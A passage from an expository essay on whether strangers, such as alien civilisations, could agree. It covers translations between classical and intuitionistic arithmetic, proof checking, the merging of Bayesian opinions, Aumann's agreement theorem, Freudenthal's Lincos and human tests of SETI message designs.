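According to the table, "A or not A" becomes "not both not-A′ and not-not-A′". An intuitionist can prove this in one step, because not-not-A′ contradicts not-A′. The translation turns excluded middle into a case of the law of non-contradiction, which both sides accept.

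The translation also works for whole proofs. The main classical step that intuitionists reject is cancelling a double "not", but they can justify it for translated statements. The step holds for equations because a calculation settles whether an equation is true. It then carries over to everything built from equations with "and", "if", "not" and "every", the only logical words left after translation. Intuitionists also accept the translated axioms of arithmetic, since each case of induction translates into another case of induction. One can therefore translate a classical proof line by line, filling in the steps an intuitionist needs.

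So intuitionists can't dismiss classical arithmetic as incoherent. If a classical proof ended in 0 = 1, its translation would be an intuitionistic proof of 0 = 1, because the translation leaves equations unchanged.

The translation loses something from the intuitionist's point of view. A classical proof that some number has a certain property becomes a proof that not every number lacks it, which an intuitionist considers a weaker claim because its proof needn't provide a way to find the number. A classical mathematician considers the two claims equivalent. If we were intuitionists and classical aliens sent us their arithmetic, we could accept a version of every theorem, and the aliens would agree that each version was equivalent to what they had sent. If the aliens were intuitionists and we were classical mathematicians, we wouldn't need to translate anything, because every proof in Heyting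 arithmetic is already a classical proof.

### Theorems that both sides accept unchanged

Many theorems need no translation. In 1978 the logician Harvey Friedman gave a short proof that Peano and Heyting arithmetic prove exactly the same statements of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that R(x, y)", where R is a relation that a calculation can check for any given x and y. Georg Kreisel had proved this earlier with a harder argument. One example is Euclid's theorem that for every number there is a larger prime, since we can calculate whether a given number is prime and larger than another. The result also covers statements that every number passes some test of this kind.

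Friedman's method starts from the translated proof. For a given x, let F be the statement "there is a y such that R(x, y)". The translation gives an intuitionist a proof of not-not-F. To an intuitionist, "not F" means "if F, then absurdity", so the proof establishes this:

if (if F, then absurdity), then absurdity

Nothing in intuitionistic logic depends on what the absurd statement is, except the rule that everything follows from it. Friedman showed that we can replace absurdity by any other statement throughout a proof, as long as we also add "or" and that statement to each equation. He chose F itself. After some simplification, the result is:

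if (if F, then F), then F

"If F, then F" is trivially true, so F follows, and the intuitionist has a proof of the original theorem.

The agreement doesn't extend to some statements that are only slightly more complicated. Classical mathematicians accept that every computer program either stops or runs forever. If Heyting arithmetic could prove this, we could extract from the proof a method for deciding which programs stop, and Turing showed that no such method exists. Friedman's result doesn't apply, because no single calculation can confirm that a program will run forever.

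The shared theorems are probably the ones that matter most to strangers who want to test each other. Each one is a claim that, for any number we choose, a search will find another number with a property we can check. Both sides can choose a number, run the search and look at the result.

### Checking a proof without accepting it

People who disagree about logic can still agree to some extent about proofs. A formal proof is a finite list of lines in which each line is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. The rules depend only on the shapes of the lines. Suppose the first three lines below are premises.

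1. P
2. P → Q
3. Q → R
4. Q
5. R

Suppose also that the only rule allows a new line if some earlier line consists of another earlier line, then an arrow, then the new line. Line 4 passes because line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 4. Line 5 passes because line 3 consists of line 4, an arrow and line 5. If line 5 were "P → R", a checker would reject it because this rule doesn't produce it, even though it follows from the premises.

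To do this, a listener must be able to tell the symbols apart and recognise each one when it recurs. It has to find where each line begins and ends, keep earlier lines available and compare strings of symbols. It also has to match particular strings to a general pattern, and accept the line only if they fit. It doesn't need to know what P means or what the arrow stands for. A Turing machine can do all of this. Unlike Bob in an interactive proof, the listener doesn't need random numbers or replies from the sender.

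The last two abilities resemble the ones that Harry and the Tortoise lack. Checking a line means applying a general rule to one case and then acting because its condition holds. In *Limiting logical pluralism* (2019), Finn argues that all adequate rival logics rest on a shared basic logic that includes counterparts of modus ponens and the inference from "all" to an instance. This seems right for proof checking, at least if the counterparts can be very limited and deal only with patterns of symbols. The checker also needn't hold them as beliefs. Devitt and Roberts give the example of an old mechanical calculator, whose gears are built to add correctly although the rules of addition aren't stored in it. A checker's own rules could work the same way, which would avoid Carroll's regress.

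A listener who has checked a proof knows that it follows the stated rules. To believe the conclusion, the listener must also accept the premises and think that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. An intuitionist can check a classical proof of "A or not A", agree that it contains no mistakes and still not accept the conclusion. If the proof is in arithmetic, the intuitionist can then apply Gödel and Gentzen's translation, which also works by rearranging symbols, and accept the translated proof.

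## Does shared evidence remove differences in starting beliefs?

A listener who has checked every step of a proof must still decide whether to believe its premises, and for premises about the world, that decision usually depends on evidence. But two reasoners with different priors can see the same five balls, follow Bayes' rule and still disagree, with one giving the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red and the other 2/7. Seeing more balls might bring their predictions together. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when the predictions of such reasoners converge as they see the same data. Statisticians call this convergence merging of opinions.

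### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". Suppose Laura and Rufus see the same endless series of observations, and Rufus is "not too opinionated", meaning that he gives probability zero only to events that Laura also gives probability zero. Then, by the theorem, Laura can be certain that their predictions will merge.

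To state this exactly, let P be Rufus's prior and Q Laura's. After n observations, their largest disagreement is:

d_n = the largest value of |P(A given the data so far) − Q(A given the data so far)| for any event A

The event A may concern the next observation or the whole future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, proves that if Q(A) = 0 for every event A with P(A) = 0, then d_n tends to 0 with probability 1 according to Q. If P(A) = 0 also holds for every event A with Q(A) = 0, then Rufus assigns probability 1 to merging too.

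The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that Laura and Rufus assigned to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, Laura is certain that this ratio will settle at some positive number. If she and Rufus kept making very different predictions, new observations would keep moving the ratio up or down, so it could not settle.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni showed in *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on this Bayesian reading the theorem concerns only a reasoner's beliefs. Laura is certain, but the theorem does not guarantee that the world will behave as she expects.

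### Three reasoners at a barrel

Someone draws a ball from a barrel, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Laura and Rufus both believe that every draw has the same unknown chance p of being red. Laura treats all values of p as equally likely, so she predicts by Laplace's rule. Rufus expects p to be close to 1. Statisticians call Laura's prior Beta(1,1) and Rufus's Beta(50,1). After R red and W white balls, a reasoner with a Beta(a,b) prior predicts:

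P(next ball is red) = (R + a) / (R + W + a + b)

Rufus therefore starts as if he had already seen 49 more red balls than Laura.

A third reasoner, Ivo, uses the upside-down rule (W + 1) / (R + W + 2), which gave 2/7 after four reds and a white. The table shows the probability each reasoner assigns to the next ball being red if six in every ten balls so far have been red.

| Red balls so far | Laura | Rufus | Ivo |
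|---|---|---|---|
| None drawn yet | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0.500 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.583 | 0.918 | 0.417 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.598 | 0.728 | 0.402 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.400 |

Laura and Rufus each spread some belief over the whole range of p, however unevenly, so they meet the theorem's condition in both directions. They began 0.48 apart and are now less than 0.02 apart.

They agree less about the long run. After the 1,000 draws, Laura thinks it about 75% likely that the share of red will eventually settle below 61%, while Rufus thinks it about 29% likely. After 100,000 draws with the same share of red, their largest disagreement about any future event would be about 5 percentage points. QuantEcon simulated 80 series of coin tosses for two reasoners who began by giving heads probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9. After 2,000 tosses, their largest disagreement still averaged 30 percentage points.

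(Strictly, the theorem does not cover a barrel where p is exactly 0.6, because Laura and Rufus each gave that exact value probability zero, as they did every other exact value. QuantEcon uses a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, to show that such reasoners merge in this case too.)

Shared evidence can also increase disagreement for a while. Another QuantEcon example has five possible outcomes. One reasoner gives each a probability of 1/5. The other gives outcome 1 a probability of 0, outcomes 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/5 each, and outcome 5 a probability of 2/5. Their largest disagreement is 1/5. If both learn that the outcome is 1 or 2, it rises to 1/2, because the first reasoner now considers the two equally likely and the second is certain of outcome 2.

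### Why Ivo does not learn

Ivo's rule gives the correct chances for an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, someone puts the ball back and adds another of the opposite colour. After R red and W white draws, the urn holds W + 1 red and R + 1 white balls, so the chance of drawing red is the one Ivo gives. He predicts as if he were certain that the barrel works this way.

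If we add a ball of the same colour instead, we get Laura's rule, which is Pólya's urn. Its share of red can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, as *From Polya urns to the OK Corral* (2010) explains. Ivo's urn is a case of Friedman's urn. Freedman (1965) proved in *Bernard Friedman's Urn* that its share of red tends to 1/2. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved a more general theorem in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, which implies the same result. The share can settle only where it equals the chance of adding a red ball. When the share of red in Ivo's urn is x, the chance of adding a red ball is 1 − x, and the two are equal only when x is 1/2.

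Ivo therefore gives probability zero to the share of red settling between 0.55 and 0.65, whereas Laura gives it 10%, so the theorem's condition fails. It also fails in the other direction, because Ivo is certain that the share will tend to exactly 1/2 and Laura gives that probability zero. Their largest disagreement is 1 at the start and stays at 1 whatever they see. If half the balls really were red, both would come to give the next ball a probability near 0.5 of being red, but they would still disagree completely about whether the share would settle at exactly 1/2.

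The 600 red balls surprise Ivo greatly, because he expected about 500, give or take nine or so. But he has no other hypothesis to turn to. If he had at first given Laura's prior even a one-in-a-billion chance, and the red balls had been spread fairly evenly through the draws, the same draws would have brought him over to her view.

Laura has a similar problem with exact laws, such as the law that all ravens are black. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Marcus Hutter applies Laplace's rule to ravens. After 1,000 black ravens, Laura gives the next one a probability of 1001/1002 of being black. But she gives only about 1/2 to the next thousand all being black, about 1/1000 to the next million, and zero to an endless series of black ravens. Suppose someone else starts with a probability of 1/2 that all ravens are black, and otherwise shares Laura's prior. After the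 same 1,000 ravens, that person gives the law a probability of 1001/1002, while Laura still gives it zero. The evidence has widened their disagreement about the law, even though they nearly agree about the next raven.

### How much error a universal prior allows

A universal prior gives some weight to every pattern that a program can produce, so it is open to all such laws. Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong its predictions can be in total. Suppose the data come from a process μ whose probabilities a program can compute. Let e_t be the difference between the probability that the universal prior gives to the t-th symbol being 1 and the true probability. A version of the bound that follows from Hutter's paper is:

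expected value of (e_1² + e_2² + e_3² + ...) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum covers infinitely many predictions but is finite, so the errors must eventually become very small.

If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the limit is about 69. A prediction that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of predictions that are wrong by 0.1 or more is at most about 6,900.

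By the invariance theorem, switching to a different universal machine changes K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits. Each extra bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the limit. The limit therefore doubles if the program is 100 bits longer on the new machine, and rises by about 690,000 if it is a million bits longer.

The bound also doesn't show when the errors will happen, and they may all come at the beginning. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats the bound as the main justification for using the universal prior on long sequences of low complexity, but a radio message may be too short to benefit from it. A predictor's probabilities could be wrong by 0.2 for all 1,679 bits of the Arecibo message without the sum of the squared errors exceeding a limit of 69.

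### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior have used merging to answer the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary. Any two universal priors give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of each other's weight, so they give probability zero to the same events. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, they almost certainly merge. ("Almost certainly" matters, because Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.)

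Defenders of universal priors say that real reasoners can approximate one, even though no computer can use it exactly. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth argues that they cannot rely on both this response and the convergence theorem. For every computable prior, Putnam's argument constructs a sequence that the prior fails to learn, and the prior gives that whole sequence probability zero. Different approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, so they need not meet the theorem's condition.

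Two people with computable priors can see the same evidence and still end up disagreeing. Suppose Fay is certain that the data come from a fair coin, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads. Gus gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2 and an endless series of 0s the other 1/2. After twenty 0s, Fay still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while Gus is almost certain of it. If a 1 ever appears, Gus drops his second hypothesis and agrees with Fay from then on. Fay is certain at the start that a 1 will appear, but Gus gives a probability of 1/2 to seeing only 0s, in which case their beliefs will move towards complete disagreement.

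Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If one reasoner gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must give some probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

We could avoid this by accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same events. But these approximations would then all rule out some of the same computable patterns, an assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Alternatively, a reasoner might say that its real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating. But Neth doubts that a physical system can have an uncomputable prior.

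Neth's argument removes the guarantee that computing minds will agree, but it does not show that they will disagree. Two such minds may well have priors that merge, but this would be because of assumptions they happen to share, not because both approximate a universal prior.

### Agreeing about the next observation

Laura and the raven believer can agree on what to expect from each new raven without agreeing on what is true of all ravens. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this kind of agreement weak merging, because it concerns only the next observation. Perhaps strangers could accept agreement limited to predictions like these.

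Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, use Martin-Löf randomness to work out which data produce weak merging between computable priors. Roughly, a sequence is random relative to a prior if it passes every computable statistical test that sequences pass with probability 1 under that prior. For a fair coin, one such test is whether the share of heads tends to 1/2.

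They also need a measure of how close two priors are at the start. This measure is the logarithm of the ratio of Fay's probability for the data to Gus's, averaged using Fay's probabilities. Gus never gives a sequence less than half the probability Fay gives it, so this average can't exceed ln 2, however long the data. Gus's prior is therefore close enough to Fay's, but Fay's is not close enough to Gus's. With the roles swapped, the average uses Gus's probabilities, and he gives a probability of one half to an endless run of 0s. On that run, the ratio of his probability to Fay's doubles with almost every symbol, so the average grows without limit.

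Their main theorem covers computable priors that give every finite sequence some probability. A sequence is random relative to a reasoner's prior exactly when the reasoner's next-step predictions merge quickly with those of every other such prior that is close enough. "Quickly" means that the differences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, have a finite sum. If the limit on the average must also be computable, the theorem gives a slightly weaker property called Schnorr randomness.

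So the data that look typical to Fay are exactly those on which she will quickly come to agree with everyone whose prior was close enough to hers. This is more informative than a theorem that holds "with probability 1", because it identifies the data on which beliefs merge. But the priors must still be close, and Huttegger and colleagues accept that this requires reasoners to share some basic assumptions about what they are observing.

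### Learning from what others believe

Strangers might also persuade each other by reporting their opinions. QuantEcon contrasts the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, where reasoners have different priors and the same data, with a theorem from Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), where they have the same prior and different data. Aumann proved that if two reasoners have a common prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

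A well-known example shows how reasoners can reach this point by talking. Someone draws one of nine balls numbered 1 to 9, all equally likely. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. Each knows what the other could have learned. They want to know the probability that the number is 3 or 4. The ball drawn is number 1.

1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces 1/3. If it were 7, 8 or 9, she would have announced 0, so everyone can now rule those out.
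2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he announces 1/2. If it were 5 or 6, he would have announced 0.
3. Ann announces 1/3 again. If the number were 4, she would now know it and would have announced 1.
4. Ben can therefore rule out 4, and he changes his answer to 1/3.

Ann's second announcement changes Ben's mind although it repeats her first.

Aumann's proof starts from what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for the event is 1/3, then it would be 1/3 given any information she could have that is consistent with the common knowledge. Averaging over these possibilities gives 1/3 as the probability of the event given only the common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to Ben's probability. Since Ann and Ben have the same prior and the same common knowledge, their probabilities must be equal.

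The argument fails if the priors differ. Even if Laura and Ivo made their rules, data and predictions common knowledge, Laura would still give the next ball a 0.6 probability of being red and Ivo would give it 0.4. Neither would learn anything about the barrel from the other's prediction, because each would already know how the other arrived at it.

Common knowledge is also hard to establish by radio. Ben can learn from Ann's announcements only because he knows what she might have seen and trusts her to be honest and calculate correctly. An alien listener would have to know all this about us, and know that we knew it. If Ann lived ten light years from Ben, he would hear her second announcement 30 years after she sent her first. Still, the need for a common prior is the more serious obstacle, because more conversation could supply much of the missing knowledge but would not by itself change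 the priors.

### Where priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that reasoners can't always excuse a disagreement by saying that they have different priors, or starting beliefs. A prior has causes, such as genes or upbringing, and a reasoner can have beliefs about those causes, which Hanson calls a pre-prior. He requires that a reasoner who starts from the pre-prior and then learns which priors everyone received should arrive at the prior they actually have.

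Hanson describes two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to their different priors. Under his condition, neither of them can believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior. Someone who believed that would have no reason to prefer the prior they received. Hanson concludes that reasoners who meet the condition and agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

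Suppose Laura and Ivo are machines, and both learn that an engineer tossed a coin to decide which machine got which rule. The coin had nothing to do with the barrel, so neither machine has a reason to favour its own rule. If they start by giving the two rules equal weight, they can update those weights using the balls drawn. Laura's rule gave four reds and then a white a probability of 1/30, and Ivo's gave it 1/144. Laura's rule now has about 83% of the weight, and both machines put the probability that the next ball is red at about 0.64.

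This gives reflective reasoners a good reason to treat their priors as open to question. It has no effect on a mind that never considers where its prior came from. Two minds could also have different pre-priors, and the same problem would then arise for those.

Evolution on two planets also isn't much like a coin toss, because natural selection tends to remove expectations that do badly in the local environment. Each species therefore has some reason to trust its own prior about conditions at home, and should likewise give weight to the other species' prior about conditions on the other planet. Species that agreed about this might bring their beliefs closer together, but they would first need to learn a lot about each other's history.

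### What strangers could check

Strangers cannot confirm from a finite exchange that they meet the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. *Friedman vs Pólya* (2025) considers an urn that sometimes follows Pólya's scheme and sometimes Friedman's. The share of each colour tends to 1/2, however rarely Friedman's scheme applies. Suppose an alien believes that the barrel is such an urn and that Friedman's scheme, which adds a ball of the opposite colour, applies to only one draw in a hundred. The alien's predictions would match Laura's almost exactly for a long time, although it has already ruled out nearly everything she expects about the long run.

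But this disagreement might never matter to either of them. For most practical purposes, strangers need to give reasonable weight to the same hypotheses about what they will actually observe, not agree about the endless future. Species that have to find food and avoid danger may well give weight to the same hypotheses about objects and regular events in their surroundings, but they have less reason to do so for hypotheses about each other's intentions.

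Testimony can also work without a common prior if the listener can test it. Suppose we receive a radio message whose senders claim to predict the dimming of stars. We give a 1 in 1,000 chance that they can do this reliably, and we assume that otherwise each prediction has an even chance of being right. If their first 20 predictions all come true, Bayes' rule raises our probability that they are reliable to more than 99.9%. We don't need to know the senders' prior or how they reached their predictions. But someone who started with a probability of zero that the senders were reliable would stay at zero, however many predictions came true.

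## Can a message explain itself to a stranger?

Before astronomers can test a prediction about dimming stars, they have to recognise it as one. If the senders live thousands of light years away, nobody can answer questions about what they meant, so the message has to include everything a reader needs to learn its language. The most detailed plan for such a message is Lincos (short for "lingua cosmica"), which the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published as a book in 1960. Other researchers have since invented their own messages and tried them on people, who solved several.

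### Learning Lincos from the beginning

A sender can't point at things by radio. *Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980) therefore begins with mathematics, because four pulses can both stand for the number four and be an example of it. Almost every other word is an arbitrary signal whose meaning the receiver has to work out from examples.

His first idea is to send four pulses, a new signal POF, two pulses, a new signal RIK and six pulses. He means "4 plus 2 equals 6", but a receiver could take it as "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums would not help, because every correct sum fits both readings. So he first introduces "equals" in sentences where it is the only unknown word, and then introduces "plus".

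The book follows the same policy. *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (Bassi, 1992) reproduces many of the book's examples, including most of those in this table. The dots are pulses, and the other signs stand for signals that at first mean nothing to the receiver.

| What the receiver gets, with many similar examples | What the receiver should conclude |
|---|---|
| ····· > ··· | ">" means "is greater than" |
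| ··· < ····· | "<" means "is less than" |
| ···· = ···· | "=" means "equals" |
| ···· + ·· = ······ | "+" means "plus" |
| · = 1, ·· = 10, ··· = 11, ···· = 100 | The senders write numbers in binary |
| 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, 4 + 13 > 2 + 13, 4 + 1 > 2 + 1, then 4 + a > 2 + a | "a" can be any number |
| ?x x + 2 = 7, then "if x + 2 = 7, then x = 5" | "?x" asks for the number x |

Freudenthal teaches "implies" by sending pairs of formulas in which the second follows from the first. He introduces "and so on" with fractions whose digits repeat, such as 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. He names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing the receiver some numbers that belong to it and some that don't.

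Freudenthal teaches time next. He sends a new word Dur, one long pulse, "equals", a new word Sec and a number. He repeats this with pulses of other lengths, and the number always changes in proportion. The receiver can conclude that Dur means duration and Sec is a unit of time. A clock then starts ticking on its own wavelength and continues through the rest of the programme. To teach the word for "happen", Freudenthal makes a noise between two ticks, then sends a sentence that contains the two clock times, the new word and a copy of the noise.

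### Good answers and true ones

Freudenthal next wants to describe human behaviour. He has no words yet for bodies or movement, so all his characters can do is talk about mathematics. In one conversation, Ha asks Hb for the x such that 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies "Mal". Hb tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again. Hb then answers 5/2, and Ha replies "Ben".

By this stage the receiver has learned words for "true" and "false". The answer 10/4 is true, since 4 × 10/4 = 10, but Ha rejects it with "Mal" because Hb has not reduced the fraction to lowest terms. "Mal" therefore can't mean "false". Freudenthal intends "Ben" and "Mal" to mean "good" and "bad", as signs of approval and disapproval.

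Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, describes a similar conversation in which someone asks how much 100 + 1 is and gets the answer "100 + 1". The questioner says that the statement is true but that making it was bad. In later examples, unclear answers are also bad, as are answers from characters nobody had asked. Latronico thinks the only thing these cases have in common is that they break rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975, such as being truthful, informative and relevant.

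A receiver could easily find a different pattern at first, such as "true and as short as possible." That pattern fits both 5/2 and 101, but it doesn't explain why a character should not answer a question meant for someone else. To see why such an answer is bad, the receiver probably has to know from its own experience what conversations are for.

The receiver must also be willing to revise what it has learned. Freudenthal first uses "know" only for characters who have been told the answer, which suggests that knowing something requires being told it. Contrary to this rule, a character called Hb then knows about a noise that nobody has told him about, and explains that he "perceived" it. Latronico points out that a machine applying the rule strictly could conclude that "perceive" means "say something false". To understand the word as Freudenthal intended, the receiver has to assume that the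 senders are telling the truth and have something new to say, and then relax the rule.

In the last part of the book, characters notice the same event at different times, and Freudenthal uses the delays to define distance. Receivers can work out our unit of length from the speed of light, and more precisely from a formula for the light that hydrogen emits. The characters also throw things and play ball. Eventually Freudenthal can give the masses and orbits of the planets and indicate which one we live on. He needed several hundred pages to introduce about 200 words outside mathematics and logic. He planned a second volume on matter, anatomy and more of human behaviour, but it never appeared.

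### What the receiver must already have

Freudenthal assumes that the receivers have minds like ours, though not necessarily bodies like ours. Juba and Sudan see this as the problem with his scheme, because "humanlike" can cover any assumption the method turns out to need.

The receivers need a radio that can measure the length and frequency of signals, and they need to know what numbers are. Freudenthal gives examples of numbers but no definition, and Bassi notes that Freudenthal left out Peano's axioms on purpose. Assuming that the receivers know numbers is safe if Minsky is right that evolving intelligences all discover arithmetic.

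Receivers must also understand pauses. Freudenthal uses them as punctuation, with longer pauses between larger units, and calls them "self-explanatory". A species that ends its sentences with a special sound might treat silence as another symbol. It could still discover what the pauses do by studying where they occur, so this assumption seems fairly safe too.

Understanding the conversations requires more. Bassi says the receivers must have a language of their own that handles context and implication much as human languages do. They also have to realise that Ha and Hb are characters in a play and follow the action as an audience would.

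Above all, receivers must generalise from examples as humans do. Latronico observes that examples of "=" with the numbers 1 to 5 do not formally justify using it with 6. Juba and Sudan distinguish the assumption that the sender gives enough examples to make the intended concept obvious from the assumption that the receiver connects that concept with the new symbol. They could not work out how many examples are enough in general.

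Even an unlimited number of examples may not be enough. The sentence "···· = ····" would also be true if "=" meant "is not greater than", and so would every other correct equation. To reject this reading, receivers have to notice that the senders never send "··· = ·····", and reason that they would have if "=" meant that. This requires an inference about the senders' intentions, and Latronico argues that Freudenthal's whole method depends on such inferences.

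### Why Lincos begins with number and time

The only words in Lincos that are examples of what they mean are groups of pulses, which stand for numbers, and long pulses, which stand for durations. In Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026), Daniele Sansoni traces this choice to intuitionism, which was founded by Freudenthal's mentor, L. E. J. Brouwer. Brouwer thought that numbers come from our experience of time. On his account, a person notices one sensation give way to another, and by repeating this step the mind produces 1, 2, 3 and so on. A series of pulses and silences gives the receiver much the same experience.

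If so, the influence is ironic, because Brouwer thought that language could not carry a thought from one mind to another. He thought a speaker could at best prompt the listener to construct a similar thought, with no guarantee that the two would match. Freudenthal never mentions Brouwer in the book, so the evidence is indirect. Latronico offers a simpler explanation, that number and time are the only subjects a sender can demonstrate by radio. This nearly explains the choice, but a signal can also demonstrate its own frequency, and Freudenthal introduces wavelength in much the same way as duration.

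Sansoni also reports that the historian Anna Lentink compared Lincos with Freudenthal's work on teaching. Freudenthal expects aliens to know the mathematics but not the language, which is the reverse of what a teacher expects of schoolchildren.

### Whether Lincos could teach anything new

Freudenthal presented Lincos as a step towards the universal symbolic language that Leibniz had hoped for. Bassi thinks this aim conflicts with being understood. Whenever Freudenthal had to choose between the two, he made the language less formal. Lincos has no mechanical test for whether an expression is meaningful. A question mark introduces most questions, but "why" questions have the same form as statements. Later conversations are full of abbreviations that readers can interpret only from context. Freudenthal accepted all this, and wrote that full formalisation is suitable when nobody has anything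 to communicate.

Fixed symbols and strict punctuation help a stranger greatly at the start, because they provide regularities to discover. Bassi may therefore go too far in suggesting that formalising a language and communicating in it tend to exclude each other. The conflict becomes serious when the subject has no exact rules, as with politeness, which Freudenthal also tries to teach.

Latronico's more fundamental objection is that Freudenthal's account of distance in terms of delays tells receivers which of their ideas he means if they already have an idea of space, but would not give that idea to anyone who lacked it. Latronico concludes that Lincos is "a mere vocabulary", a list of names for things the receiver already knows. Similarly, the lesson on "implies" can only name an inference that receivers already make.

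But a vocabulary can be enough to tell receivers something new. If they have their own concepts of mass and distance and have learned our words for them, they can learn the mass of the Earth from a message. Latronico's objection therefore refutes the idea that a message could educate a mind from nothing, but Freudenthal could still inform receivers who already had concepts similar to ours.

### A blind test with pencil and paper

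Nobody can test Lincos on aliens, but *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) reports a test of a related design on a human. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Michael Busch, a planetary scientist, wrote a message of about 75 kilobits, not counting repeats, and Rachel Reddick, a physicist, tried to read it without knowing the code. Her copy was missing a random 10–20% from the beginning and about 2% of the rest, as if astronomers had tuned in late and their telescope had sometimes been offline.

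The message consisted of blocks of eight digits. Reddick noticed that two blocks were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often. One often came immediately before the other, but never immediately after it. She concluded that they were a closing and an opening bracket, since ")(" occurs wherever one statement follows another, and "()" would enclose nothing. She then found many statements with the same block on both sides of one symbol, and others with different blocks on either side of another. She identified these symbols as "equals" and "does not equal", and went on to work out the numbers, variables and arithmetic.

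To get from mathematics to physics, Busch used quantities that are the same in any units, such as the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, which is about 1,836. Reddick found this transition the hardest part. After it, she recognised the chemical formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water, and used them as a short cut that Busch had not intended. She finally identified the Sun, the planets and the Earth's oxygen-rich atmosphere. The work took her about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper.

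Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates, who each spent no more than an hour on it. Three found the brackets, and two of those also worked out "equals", "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers.

This is good evidence that someone can learn a notation from examples alone, without using a dictionary or asking the sender anything. It is much weaker evidence about aliens. Reddick knew in advance that, unlike earlier messages, this one was not a picture with a prime number of dots in each row, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. Busch also mistakenly gave the mathematical constant e as 2.78183 instead of about 2.71828, and Reddick identified it anyway, which illustrates how much the two shared. Aliens could have corrected the error using the correct value he gave for e², but only if they knew or suspected which number he meant.

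Busch and Reddick saw no apparent theoretical limits on communicating intelligibly with unknown extraterrestrials. One success between two scientists with similar training can't support such a broad conclusion.

### Two million digits on social media

Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien signals, had run a smaller test in 1962. He sent an early version of the Arecibo message to nine colleagues and got one answer, from Bernard Oliver. Oliver's reply was another string of 0s and 1s that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass, so he had evidently realised that Drake's message was a picture. About a year later, an electronics engineer also solved the message after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code-breakers.

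*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) tells this story and reports a far larger test. In April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook. The total is 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits form seven pages, each 359 dots wide and 757 high. The first page shows a frame, the second lists the numbers from 0 to 756, and the third lists the first 757 primes. The others show a wave, an alien, an antenna and some astronomical objects.

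Heller put two numbers above each picture, one for a length and one for a time. The units came from the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Some solvers used the more common version of these units, in which Planck's constant is divided by 2π, and found that their results were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They could correct this because Heller had deliberately included a clue in the message: the length above the wave had to match the wavelength of the signal. Even human physicists use two conventions for these units, and solvers could tell which one applied only from this clue.

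By the deadline in June, Heller had received 66 correct solutions from 71 people. About half had worked independently, and the rest had used online discussions, including one that gave the solution away. Most of the solvers lived in Western Europe or on the east coast of North America, and none lived in Africa, China or India. At least two thirds had a university degree, mostly in natural science, but two were still at school.

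Heller also helped everyone by asking six questions, such as how tall the aliens typically are and how long they live. The numbers above the alien's picture represent 2.45 metres and 180 years. Without the questions, a reader could have taken 180 years as the age of that individual or of the picture. Heller admits that the questions may have led people to the right interpretations.

Solvers sometimes found patterns that Heller had not intended. One pointed out that 359 is the largest prime number below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. Heller could say this was a coincidence because he had written the message, and he could also tell people whether their solutions were right. Readers of a real message would have no one to check their interpretations.

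He concedes that "a truly blind test is impossible" on Earth, because modern communications have ended the independence of human cultures. The same limit applies to Drake's and Busch's tests. In all three, human readers solved a message written by another human, and most of the known solvers had learned the same science as the sender. We therefore can't learn from these tests which steps a reader with a different kind of mind would be unable to follow.

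### Finding the shape of a picture

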